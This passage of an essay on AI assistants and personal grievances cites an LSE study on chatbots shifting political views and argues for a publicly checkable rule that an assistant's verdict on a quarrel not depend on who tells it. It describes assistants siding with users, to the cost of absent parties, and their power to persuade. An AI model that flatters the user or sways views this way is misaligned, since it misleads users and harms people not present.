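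These experiments probably overstate how much an assistant could change a settled grievance, because they were about public policy rather than people's own lives. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) also reports that the researchers think long, fact-filled conversations may be hard to achieve outside a study.

An assistant that takes the user's side also affects hundreds of millions of quarrels, usually to the disadvantage of someone who isn't there, so a company can't avoid the problem of scale by leaving its assistant as it is. The company has to choose some rule, and it can at least choose one that outsiders can check. If the rule is that the verdict should not depend on who tells the story, anyone can test it by describing the same quarrel from both sides. A hidden instruction to oppose certain grievances would be much harder to detect.
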